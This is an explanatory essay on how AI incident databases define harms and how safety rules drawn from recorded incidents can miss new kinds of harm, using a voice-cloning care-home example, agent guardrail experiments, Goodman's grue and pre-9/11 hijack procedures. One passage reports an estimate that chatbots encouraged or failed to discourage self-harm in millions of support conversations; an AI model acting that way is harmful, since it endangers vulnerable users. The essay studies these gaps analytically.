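# Safety criteria for harm categories with no recorded incidents

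## Incident records and the ways of defining a harm

A safety criterion is a test that an AI system, or something the system does, must pass to count as acceptably safe. Such tests are often based on what has already gone wrong. Several organisations keep public records of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it, and people who write rules, taxonomies and safety tests draw on those records, largely because a recorded injury is hard to dismiss as speculation. This approach is harder to apply to harms that have no recorded incidents.

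Suppose a safety team writing rules for warehouse robots searches a database of past incidents and finds robots that struck workers, pinned them against shelving or dropped loads on them. The team sets limits on speed, distance and grip. In a real incident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent, which it could have done while following all of these rules. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces news reports that 54 workers needed treatment, 24 went to hospital and one was in critical condition.

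This could defensibly be called either a new kind of harm or an old kind that the team had described too narrowly. Which is right depends on what the database's editors chose to include and how the team derived a rule from the entries.

### What the databases let in

A loose stair carpet is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. Someone who trips on it and grabs the banister has had a near miss, and someone who falls has suffered harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both the trip and the fall as incidents, and reports that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The main databases define the term differently.

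The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in November 2020, defines harm broadly, including financial loss, psychological harm, damage to reputation and interference with civil liberties as well as injury. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. An editor who receives a news story asks five questions. Did a specific event take place? Did it involve an identifiable AI system? Did that system help to cause what happened, so that the harm probably would not have happened in the same way without it? Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience? Does at least one source support the essentials?

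The near-harm test usually excludes events that a built-in safeguard stops. An event is recorded if a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an MIT tracker's figures of 1,366 distinct incidents and 5,499 reports in the database in March 2026. (A report is a source document, and many incidents have several.) The database had just over 400 incidents in December 2022, but by then its review queue had filled with submissions that described a risk and no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives three examples. China had developed an AI "prosecutor", but the expected harm had not happened yet. An article warned about deepfakes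 in internet relationships without citing a specific case. Researchers had shown that small changes to a street sign could fool a machine-learning system, but nobody had exploited the weakness. The database classifies such submissions separately as issues, meaning alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected".

The words "or be detected" widen that class a good deal. Atherton and McGregor also classify any aggregate study as an issue if it finds a harmful pattern without identifying single events. Such a pattern may well consist of harm that people have already suffered.

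The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses the word "incident" more narrowly. Its paper *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that is only potentially harmful is an AI hazard. According to techUK, a British technology trade association, the OECD places a hazard in the gravest category if it "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster. The OECD's monitor tracks both incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it finds them in international news outlets through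 a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, so an event that no news outlet covers has little chance of being recorded.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD classify near misses differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates near harm with Uber's self-driving cars, which ran red lights and are recorded in the database as Incident 8. Under the OECD's definition, the same event is a hazard if it harmed nobody. Paeth and colleagues planned to align their "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but that alone would not remove this mismatch, because Incident 8 would still be listed as an incident in the database.

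A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, puts events that did harm and events that could have done so in one category. Its definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), also requires an event to be "sudden", to be publicly known, and to amount to a crisis, an emergency, a loss or a disruption. Taken literally, "sudden" suits a crash better than a slow harm such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In that case, as Paeth and colleagues recount, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families, and it is unclear exactly when the harm began or ended. Statutes add narrower definitions.

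An unrecorded category is a class of harms with no entry in a particular set of records, whether or not such harms have ever occurred. A statement that a harm has no recorded incidents is therefore incomplete unless it names the records.

### Listing, describing and pointing

A harm category is a class of harms that fit one description, such as fraud or loss of privacy. Euro coins can illustrate the three ways to tell someone what belongs to a class.

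An extensional definition lists every member of a category. For euro coins, the list is the 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 cent coins and the 1 and 2 euro coins. An intensional definition states the conditions a thing must meet, such as being a coin that circulates as legal tender throughout the euro area. An ostensive definition points to examples and leaves the learner to infer what else belongs. A child who is shown three coins and told they are euro coins will probably be able to find a fourth, but may also mistake a metal washer for one.

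An extensional definition of fraud that uses AI is the full list of cases, which goes out of date with each new case. An intensional definition might be that someone uses AI-generated material to deceive a person into giving up money or property. For an ostensive definition, a trainer shows a new content reviewer twenty cases in which a scammer used a cloned voice to phone a parent and beg for a transfer. The reviewer has to guess whether the common feature that matters is the cloned voice, the telephone, the family tie or the deception for money. All four guesses fit the examples, but only the last also covers a chatbot that poses as a bank's help desk and talks a customer into a payment in a text chat.

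Yudkowsky (2008), in *Extensions and Intensions*, makes the point with a tiger. Point to one and say the word, and the listener may think it means a dangerous animal, or a yellow thing. Descriptions misfire too: a listener who hears only of a dangerous animal with yellow and black stripes may picture giant hornets. The essay's advice is to describe and point at the same time. (It labels pointing "extensional"; a reader's comment below it supplies the standard term, "ostensive".)

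Definitions of AI harm combine these forms in different ways. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, requires an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. This is an intensional definition, and by the AI Incident Database's own account, not every incident in its collection meets it. The OECD's definition opens with a condition, that an AI system leads to harm, and closes with a list of four sorts of harm. In principle, a harm outside the four would not count, however bad, but the list includes harm to "communities", a term broad enough that few harms would fall outside it.

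### From entries to rules

An incident database is a list of particular events. A rule that treated it as an extensional definition would forbid only those 1,366 events, such as a robot puncturing a can on a particular Wednesday morning, and none of them will happen again. A useful rule has to cover events that resemble the recorded ones, and somebody has to decide what counts as resemblance. Rules that people learn from incidents are therefore usually ostensive, meaning that they define a harm by pointing to examples, in this case the database entries.

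Safety teams could draw different rules from the bear repellent entry. One team might keep bear repellent away from robots, another might do the same for all pressurised cans, and a third for anything that could poison the air if it leaked. All three rules fit the incident and differ only in which other cases they cover, so the entry is not enough to determine which rule is correct. A team that writes down a general condition is therefore adding something that the record does not contain.

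*Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* describes the AI Incident Database's aim as making harms less likely to recur. It promises that harms from "failures of imagination" will happen only once, which accepts that they will happen a first time. McGregor and colleagues expected large collections of harmful cases to "come to define safety testing throughout industry". As a modest first step in generalising from known incidents, they proposed the variant, a separate incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as a known one.

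Software can do some of the matching. Russo and colleagues built a method that links a new report to the incident it belongs to. It converts the text of the report and of every past incident into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), scores how similar the report is to each incident, and ranks the incidents from most to least similar. They used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, and left out issues, which are harms that have not occurred, because nobody can reliably tie them to a past event. This is sensible for grouping news stories. If a safety team used the method to decide which old rule applies to an unfamiliar harm, it would get back the most similar old case, even if the two had little in common, unless the team also set a minimum score.

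### New category, new severity, new mechanism

People call a harm unprecedented for different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

Sometimes a potential harm fits a recorded category but would be more severe than any recorded case. The AI Incident Database includes an incident in which an autonomous car killed a pedestrian. A software fault that sent a thousand cars through red lights on one evening could kill far more people, but those would still be traffic deaths, a category already in the database. MIT's tracker records severity separately, giving each incident a classification and a severity score across ten categories of harm.

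In other cases a familiar harm arrives by a new mechanism, such as fraud committed with a cloned voice. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that sort incidents by why the system failed from those, such as CSET's, that sort them by what damage followed. The first kind can lack a category for an incident even when the harm is familiar. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a taxonomy based on technical methods from before the transformer (the neural-network design behind current language models) would now put most incidents under "other".

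A new category in the strict sense involves damage to something that no existing class of harm covers. Such categories are hard to recognise, partly because editors can create a category without any new event. The October 2026 version of Atherton and McGregor's guide added terms for harmed interests, including "epistemic integrity", for incidents that impair the ability of an audience or institution to know or verify things, although the archive had already included deceptive synthetic media for years.

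How a rule needs to be repaired depends on what is new about the harm. If a known harm gets worse, the old rule still applies, but its limits may be too loose. If a known harm occurs through a new mechanism, a rule about outcomes still covers it, but a rule that names the old mechanism does not. A new category of harm can fall outside both kinds of rule.

The punctured can could be classed as a known harm by a new mechanism or as a new kind of harm, depending on how broadly the fictional team chose to define its categories. "A warehouse robot injured workers" is an accurate description that places the event with the collisions the team already had on file. "An automated machine released a chemical irritant into an occupied building" is also accurate, but the team's records contain nothing like it.

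Whether a harm has a recorded precedent depends on how broadly its category is defined. "Harm to people" has had entries since the databases opened, so no injury will ever be new under that category, while a narrow enough definition makes every event the first of its kind. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident categories can be exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its monitor's material into 14 thematic clusters, but another analyst could have chosen 10 or 40. According to the AI Incident Database, automated classification makes it possible to re-sort old incidents under a new taxonomy. A category can therefore gain its first entry, or lose its only one, without any new incident. Anyone who wants to claim that a harm is without precedent has to fix the categories before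 searching the records, because categories chosen afterwards can be drawn to support either answer.

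## Whether rules built from incidents leave other harms unconstrained

Suppose a safety team fixes its categories first, searches the records and finds one category empty. All its rules come from the other categories. Four premises lead to the conclusion that those rules do nothing about the missing kind of harm:

1. The rules take their content only from recorded incidents.
2. An unrecorded category adds nothing to that content.
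3. No rule written for another category reaches the unrecorded one.
4. Anything that no rule reaches may go ahead.

So the rules leave the unrecorded category unconstrained.

The argument is valid. If the first two premises are true, nobody wrote a rule for the category. If the third is also true, the rules for other categories don't cover it either, and by the fourth, whatever no rule covers is permitted. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject at least one premise, and each of the four is false of some real set of rules.

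### A worked example

A company sells software that reads text aloud in a voice copied from a recording. The company's incident file has three categories: fraud, election deception and swatting (a false emergency call that sends armed police to somebody's home). The company writes a rule for each, so the software refuses scripts in which a copied voice asks for money, a candidate's voice tells people when or whether to vote, or a voice reports an emergency to the police, but it reads any other script.

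A care home then buys the product to calm a resident with dementia. Every evening, a speaker beside her bed plays a message in her dead husband's voice saying he is on his way home. She stops eating supper because she wants to wait for him. The software blocks only requests for money, calls to the police and mentions of an election, so it reads this script.

Here is how someone might object to the argument, with the premise that each objection attacks.

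| Objection | Premise attacked | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The rule writers knew things that were not in the file | 1 | A former nurse on the team adds a rule about people with dementia |
| The file holds warnings as well as incidents | 2 | A care worker's complaint, filed before anyone came to harm, prompts a rule |
| A rule can reach further than the cases behind it | 3 | After the fraud cases the team bans copying any voice without the speaker's consent, and the husband never gave his |
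| The software need not read whatever the rules fail to mention | 4 | The company allows only listed uses, and this is not one of them |

### What goes into rules besides incidents

Few rule writers work from incidents alone. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) used 35 reported incidents from 2019 to 2023 to develop a taxonomy of harms from speech generators. But they first labelled those incidents with harms named in earlier taxonomies, at least one of which came from a review of published research. The old categories proved hard to reconcile, so they borrowed from environmental risk assessment the idea of a pathway to harm, which traces how a harm comes about and whom it affects. They then sorted affected people by whether they are the subject of the generated speech, interact with it, suffer because of it or are excluded from it.

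The care home case fits that scheme, since the husband is the subject of the speech and his widow interacts with it. Although a taxonomy is not a rule, a team that asked what could go wrong for a person in each of the scheme's positions would have had a fair chance of thinking of the widow, whereas the incident file alone would not have prompted the question.

The second premise depends on what the company records. If it records only completed harm, the rule writers have no entries to work from in a category without incidents. If it also logs hazards, as the OECD's monitor does, a category without incidents can still contain a warning that they could turn into a rule.

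### How far a rule reaches

People usually write rules in general terms, so even a rule drawn from one incident covers others. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested how well this works when software writes the rules. AIR is a system for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. After each step, AIR selects the detection rules attached to the tool the agent just used. Each rule describes an incident in ordinary language, such as a sensitive file ending up in an unprotected folder, and the agent judges whether the description fits. If it does, the agent limits the damage, restores what it can and abandons the task.

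The agent then writes a second kind of rule, a guardrail, which describes the kind of plan that led to the incident. AIR compares each new plan with the guardrails and blocks any that match before the agent acts. After one agent copied a system file into a working folder, the resulting guardrail covered any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

Xiao and colleagues tried this on three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5: one that wrote and ran code, one that handled household objects in a simulated environment, and one that used a web browser. They ran each agent three times on the same random sample of risky tasks. The first round had no guardrails, and later rounds used and refined the guardrails from earlier rounds.

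| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrails at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

(The browser agent caused few incidents even without guardrails, mainly because it failed at most of its tasks.)

For the code agent, nine guardrails were enough to prevent a repeat of 54 incidents, so a typical guardrail covered several incidents. Some guardrails probably also covered more than one risk category, because the code tasks came from a collection with 25 categories, and a random sample of 100 tasks would very likely produce incidents in more than nine of them. This is only modest evidence against the third premise, because many of the categories are similar. For example, copying, listing and reading sensitive files are three separate categories.

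The result does not extend to a new kind of harm. Xiao and colleagues write that they tested protection "within the same risk distribution", and by their description the second and third rounds reused the first round's tasks. They also report that a qualitatively different risk usually needs an additional rule. A harder test would leave out a whole category of harm and check whether the remaining rules catch it, as some researchers do with trained classifiers.

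In AIR, an agent writes a guardrail only after a detection rule has identified an incident, so someone must define in advance what counts as an incident. For this test, the researchers wrote the detection rules by hand from the risk categories of their datasets. If an agent did harm outside those categories, no detection rule would match and the agent would move on to its next step. No guardrail would follow, however often the harm recurred.

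A guardrail that stopped every plan would also bring the incident count to zero, so it matters how many harmless plans the guardrails block. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browser tasks, but that check counted harmless tasks that AIR mistook for incidents, not harmless plans that the accumulated guardrails blocked.

### Why more examples do not settle it

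A longer record need not fix the meaning of a rule, as the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented a rival word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald that somebody digs up after the date. Examining another thousand emeralds before then would not help, because each would be both green and grue.

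The problem illustrated by the contrived word "grue" also arises in ordinary safety rules. When Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write detection rules, some were too narrow and others too abstract. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave missed other dangerous objects. A rule that a microwave may cause a fire hazard was so loose that it raised false alarms, and the researchers' harmless tasks included putting a potato in the microwave.

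Several rules lie between those two, including "no cutlery", "no metal" and "nothing except food". All of them fit the fork case, just as several rules fitted the punctured can of bear repellent. Even five hundred cases could not show which rule is right if all of them involved forks.

Goodman answered that people rightly prefer words with a good history of use in prediction, such as "green" rather than "grue". He called this property entrenchment. Preferring entrenched words works well for emeralds, but it is awkward for a safety team because those words describe familiar harms. A team that generalises with them will tend to extend its rules to more cases of fraud, for example, rather than to a kind of harm for which it has no established word.

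A rule built from past incidents can still work on a new category of harm. The ban on copying a voice without consent would have stopped the care home. But if the husband had recorded his voice before he died and agreed to its use, the same rule would have allowed the script, and nothing in the fraud cases that prompted the rule points to this difference. The company can find out whether its rules cover a new harm only by testing them on a case of that harm, because how well they fit the old cases is weak evidence.

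### What happens when no rule applies

The speech company's software reads any script that no rule forbids, and AIR's agents likewise proceed when no rule matches. Both have a default rule that allows any case the other rules do not mention. A default rule could instead block such cases or send them to a person for review.

The company could instead have listed permitted uses, such as audiobooks, driving directions and speech for people who have lost their own voice, and had the software refuse everything else until an employee had reviewed it. The software would then have refused the care home's script, which is not a listed use. This would have prevented the harm without the company having any more incidents on file or knowing any more about dementia.

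A permitted list also raises a version of Goodman's problem, because somebody has to decide how broad each entry is. If the company permits "reading to patients", that may include the husband's voice, but if it permits only "reading published novels to patients", a daughter who wants to record letters for her father has to apply for permission.

European food law uses a permitted list on a large scale. Under Regulation (EU) 2015/2283, a food is novel if people in the European Union did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997 and it belongs to at least one of ten broad groups, such as foods from plants, animals, fungi and cell cultures. Nobody may sell a novel food in the EU until the European Commission authorises it and adds it to the permitted list. The applicant has to supply scientific evidence that the food is safe, even if there is no evidence that it has harmed anyone.

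Like an incident database, this rule relies on past records, but it uses records of consumption, and a food without one cannot go on sale. An AIR agent, by contrast, is free to act when no relevant incident has been recorded. A record-based approach can therefore constrain new things if the default is to withhold permission.

That default also delays the sale of harmless foods. The European Food Safety Authority has nine months to give an opinion on an application, and longer if it asks for more data. The Commission then has seven months to submit a draft decision. The system before the 2015 regulation could be much slower. A company applied to the British authorities in 2003 to sell chia seed, which people in Mexico and Central America had eaten for centuries, and the Commission authorised it in October 2009, for use in bread at no more than 5 per cent. The 2015 regulation created a shorter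 route for traditional foods with at least 25 years of safe use in a country outside the EU, which gives national authorities and the food safety authority four months to raise safety objections.

A less visible drawback is that nobody applies for approval of some foods, because the studies are too expensive for a small producer. The default also does nothing about familiar dangers. Peanuts can kill people who are allergic to them, but they never had to pass this test because Europeans ate them before 1997.

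Food regulators can tolerate these delays partly because companies invent new foods slowly. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, many in combinations that no list covers. If a person had to review each unlisted action, the agent would be of little use, and the reviewer might soon start approving requests without reading them. Developers therefore have a practical reason to allow unlisted actions, which is why the fourth premise is true of so many systems.

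### Hijack procedures before September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after passengers fought back. We can use the official inquiry's findings to test the argument on rules that a great many people relied on.

Aviation security before 9/11 had largely grown out of earlier attacks. The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that decisive security action had historically come only after a disaster or the discovery of a specific plot. Jane Garvey, who headed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set the security rules, gave the commission two examples. She traced the universal screening of passengers to the hijackings of the 1960s and 1970s, when hijackers repeatedly diverted flights to Cuba. She traced checkpoints with metal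 detectors and X-ray machines to two extremely violent hijackings in 1972.

Under what the FAA called the Common Strategy, which drew on scores of hijackings, flight crews learned to accommodate hijackers, land the aircraft safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. The record supported this advice, since longer hijackings had been more likely to end peacefully. The advice assumed that hijackers wanted something they could negotiate for, usually asylum or the release of prisoners. According to one FAA official, it did not account for suicidal hijackers.

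The procedure for calling in fighter aircraft rested on similar assumptions. According to the 9/11 Commission, these were that the hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify, that there would be time to go up and down the chain of command, and that the hijackers would not use the aircraft as a missile. The fighters were to follow five miles behind and observe. On September 11, the hijackers switched off the transponders, which identify an aircraft to controllers, on three of the four flights. The longest warning the military had before any of the crashes was nine minutes.

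This case seems to fit the gap argument except for the third premise, because a rule for ordinary hijackings also applied to the new kind. As the 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights* describes, the hijackers began much as earlier ones had. They took over by force or the threat of it and sealed off the front of the aircraft. On three of the flights they claimed to have a bomb, and on three they made announcements to control the passengers. The crews had been trained not to try to overpower hijackers, and they had no reason to depart from that training.

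An existing rule covered this harm, so it was not unconstrained in the argument's sense, but the rule gave the wrong instruction. That may well have been worse than having no rule, since a crew without a procedure might have resisted. The strategy also weakened other defences. The Commission concluded that even a hardened cockpit door would have made little difference, because a pilot trained to cooperate would open it to save a flight attendant's life.

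The passengers on the fourth flight learned by telephone what had happened at the World Trade Center, information that the crews of the first three lacked. They voted on what to do and attacked the hijackers. In effect, they used the morning's incidents to replace the old rule within about an hour of the first crash.

The rules on small knives illustrate the default. The 9/11 hijackers' main weapons were knives with blades under four inches. FAA rules did not expressly prohibit these, and the 9/11 Commission notes that the guide airlines used at checkpoints explicitly permitted them. In 1993 officials had rejected a proposal to ban all knives because small blades were hard to detect and the extra false alarms would have worsened congestion at checkpoints. They weighed these drawbacks against the harms they knew about.

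The attack could have been foreseen. The 9/11 Commission called suicide hijacking "imaginable, and imagined". Hijackers had seized an airliner in 1994, most likely to blow it up over Paris but possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1998 officials ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a stolen Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. As early as 1974, Samuel Byck tried to seize a DC-9 at Baltimore, intending to crash it into the White House. The aircraft never left the gate and Byck died in a gun battle, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Whether suicide hijacking had been recorded before 2001 therefore depends on whether a failed attempt counts as an incident.

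An FAA paper of August 1999 named a "suicide hijacking operation" as one of a few main scenarios. Its analysts judged it unlikely because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue" about freeing prisoners. They had thought of a new kind of hijacking but assessed it by the aims of earlier ones. Listing a harm does not help much if the people who assess it assume that it must resemble related harms.

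A broad legal duty did not close the gap either. Staff told a 9/11 Commission hearing in January 2004 that federal law before the attacks already required the FAA to protect passengers against "criminal violence or aircraft piracy". Those words plainly cover suicide hijacking, but nobody had turned the duty into a procedure that flight attendants could follow during one, so the people on board had only the procedure based on recorded incidents.

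After the September 11 attacks, the authorities wrote new rules based on what had happened. Fortune (2026) reports that the FAA immediately banned knives and box cutters from carry-on bags, and that a law of November 2001 required reinforced cockpit doors. The new strategy for crews was "Defend the cockpit at all costs." In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit, and the reinforced door kept the captain out while the co-pilot flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. There may have been a precedent even before the doors were required, since the 9/11 Commission thought the most plausible explanation for the loss of EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999 was that one of its pilots had deliberately flown it into the sea.

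### When the argument holds

The argument is sound for a given set of rules, a given set of records and a given category when all of these conditions are met:

- The people who wrote the rules used only those records, and nobody supplements the rules with a broader duty, outside knowledge or imagined scenarios.
- The records contain no near miss, hazard report or failed attempt in the category that the writers turned into a rule.
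- No rule, as people or software actually apply it, matches any case in the category.
- The default for an unmatched case is to let it go ahead.

The third condition is the hardest to meet because a single case that matches an existing rule violates it. If the voice beside the resident's bed had also asked her to sign a cheque, the company's fraud rule would have blocked that script. Existing rules apply to at least some cases in most categories. Where a rule does match, as the Common Strategy did, the argument doesn't establish whether the rule helps.

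A weaker conclusion, that some harmful cases will go ahead, is much easier to establish. It requires only one harmful case that no rule matches and a default that allows it. This is true wherever the rules came from. A team that wrote its prohibitions entirely from imagination rather than from incidents would have the same kind of gap for any harm it failed to imagine.

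## Why a category has no recorded incidents and what that shows

The speech company's incident file contained nothing about people with dementia. That may be because copied voices don't harm them, but a category can be empty for several other reasons, most of which are not reassuring.

### Reasons for an empty category

Some harms are missing from the records because they cannot happen or almost never do. For example, a spelling checker that runs only inside a word processor will not injure a pedestrian, however many people use it.

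In other cases the technology is new. Nobody recorded a fraud with an AI-cloned voice in 1995, because no software could imitate a particular person well enough to fool a relative. The empty category was accurate then but a poor guide to the next thirty years. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds that unexpected capabilities may emerge in language models after release and create types of incident that nobody anticipated.

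A category can also have no recorded incidents because a safeguard prevents the harm. Suppose hospital software occasionally recommends a hundred times the correct dose of morphine, but the pump can't deliver any dose above a fixed limit. No patient gets an overdose, and the AI Incident Database would usually exclude these events under its near-harm test. If an administrator removed the limit because the hospital had no overdoses on record, patients would start getting overdoses.

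Harm can also go unrecorded. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

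Other harms build up gradually, with no one event to report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) mentions global warming and the loss of critical thinking, which people can measure only over months or years. Such harms are unlikely to appear in the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository, which record single events. Li and colleagues took 499 generative AI incidents from the two collections and linked only three to the resources that these systems consume.

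Finally, a harm that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. On a smaller scale, a fire might destroy a factory along with the logs of the robot that started it.

All of these cases have zero recorded incidents, so the count can't distinguish them, but other evidence sometimes can. The pump's log of refused doses would show that the safeguard was preventing incidents, and an audit of loan decisions by postcode would show that the credit model was causing unrecorded harm. For the spelling checker, knowing how the program works is enough to explain the zero.

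### From harm to database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. An incident has to pass all of them, and the credit-scoring model could fail at any one:

1. Someone must be able to detect the harm. Each rejected applicant sees one refusal, but the harm is visible only across thousands of them.
2. Someone must attribute it to an AI system. An applicant may assume that a bank clerk made the decision.
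3. Someone must make a record, and the record must survive. The lender may delete its old scores when it changes systems.
4. The record must reach a person who reports it. The lender's staff may have signed non-disclosure agreements.
5. The database must pick up the report. An article in a small local newspaper may escape its contributors.
6. The report must fit the database's definition. An editor may find a statistical pattern but no specific event.

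The fourth filter is serious even where the law requires reports. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents to the authorities, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has a mandate to consolidate them or share them with the public. California's frontier AI law covers only the most serious incidents at a few developers and doesn't require public disclosure either.

The fifth depends on few people. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they come across rather than searching for incidents.

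Losses at successive filters compound. As an illustration, suppose each of six filters independently passes half the cases that reach it. Only one case in 64 would then reach the database, and a harm that had happened 60 times would still have a 39 per cent chance of leaving no entry.

Fatal self-driving car crashes and shocking chatbot answers that spread on social media are easily recorded as incidents, but private conversations rarely are. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2024, chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations where users sought support. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for that year. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published data on its own users and models to every major chatbot. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the database contains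 almost none of these conversations.

Databases can also overcount. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may list one event twice if a newspaper returns to the story a week later. These duplicates inflate the counts for categories that journalists already cover but leave an empty category at zero.

### Recorded incidents by category

MIT's AI Risk Repository divides AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Simon Mylius used a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's incidents into these categories, and explained his method on the database's blog in April 2025. A breakdown of 988 incidents on the database's site probably dates from about the same time, since the database held 721 incidents in August 2024 and 1,366 in March 2026. The breakdown uses a 23-subdomain version of the taxonomy that leaves out multi-agent risks. It gives totals for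 only five domains and five subdomains, so some rows below come from subtraction, on the assumption that each incident has one label.

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the same taxonomy to 54,386 incidents that their software had assembled from news reports. The last column covers their six most frequent subdomains.

| Category | AI Incident Database | Share | RiskNet share |
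|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 25.6% | 19.8% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 19.5% | 11.8% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 115 | 11.6% | – |
| False or misleading information | 105 | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 104 | 10.5% | – |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 | 8.5% | – |
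| Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems | 76 | 7.7% | 5.9%; 9.1% |
| Human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm (eight subdomains) | 40 | 4.0% | – |
| Misalignment, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, AI welfare | 8 | 0.8% | – |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 6 | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 4 | 0.4% | – |

The socioeconomic and environmental domain has the fewest recorded incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses the same database, found at most three incidents there in any year from 2015 to 2025. Its six subdomains are power centralisation, inequality and worse jobs, devaluation of human effort, competitive dynamics, governance failure and environmental harm. Because each incident gets one label, at least three of these subdomains must have had no recorded incidents each year.

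Some of these categories would be nearly empty no matter how much harm occurred. "Governance failure" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" describe conditions that make harm more likely, but an incident has to be an event. If an AI system with dangerous hacking skills shut down a hospital's computers, a coder who could give only one label would probably choose cyberattacks. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, had its coders choose one subdomain for each incident and ignore any risk that the material "only fears".

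AI welfare faces a different obstacle, because the AI Incident Database admits only harm to people, property or the environment. If a sentient AI system were mistreated, the case would fail the sixth filter unless an editor counted the system as property. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy from Reddit complaints, which are filtered quite differently, and it also had nothing under AI welfare or power centralisation. This is weak evidence that the two harms are absent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines power centralisation as the concentration of power and resources in certain groups, which a person complaining about a chatbot is not well placed to observe.

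The two collections in the table differ most on cyberattacks and weapons, which make up 0.6 per cent of one and 18.2 per cent of the other. This is partly because their incidents come from different sources. About two thirds of the event reports in RiskNet come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, and most of the rest come from an archive of English-language news. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from contributors.

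The admission rules differ too. RiskNet keeps a report if its software can identify a main actor, a type of incident, a related AI system, and a time or place. The software records whether the harm was real or potential, so RiskNet apparently accepts reports of potential harm. It also allows several labels per incident, so a case in which a criminal used AI to break into a bank's computers and empty accounts could count as both a cyberattack and fraud.

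RiskNet's labels are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier against labels that experts had checked, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when software assigns wrong labels or misses right ones. The classifier scored 0.58 when every label counted equally but only 0.37 when every subdomain counted equally, which suggests that it does worse on rare subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reported that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it had not yet published the study behind this claim. Sidhu and colleagues note that the categories overlap and that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, so some disagreement would remain even with perfect software.

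So neither figure is a good estimate of how much AI harm involves cyberattacks or weapons. But a team that had seen only the six incidents in the AI Incident Database would have badly misjudged how often the news reports such cases.

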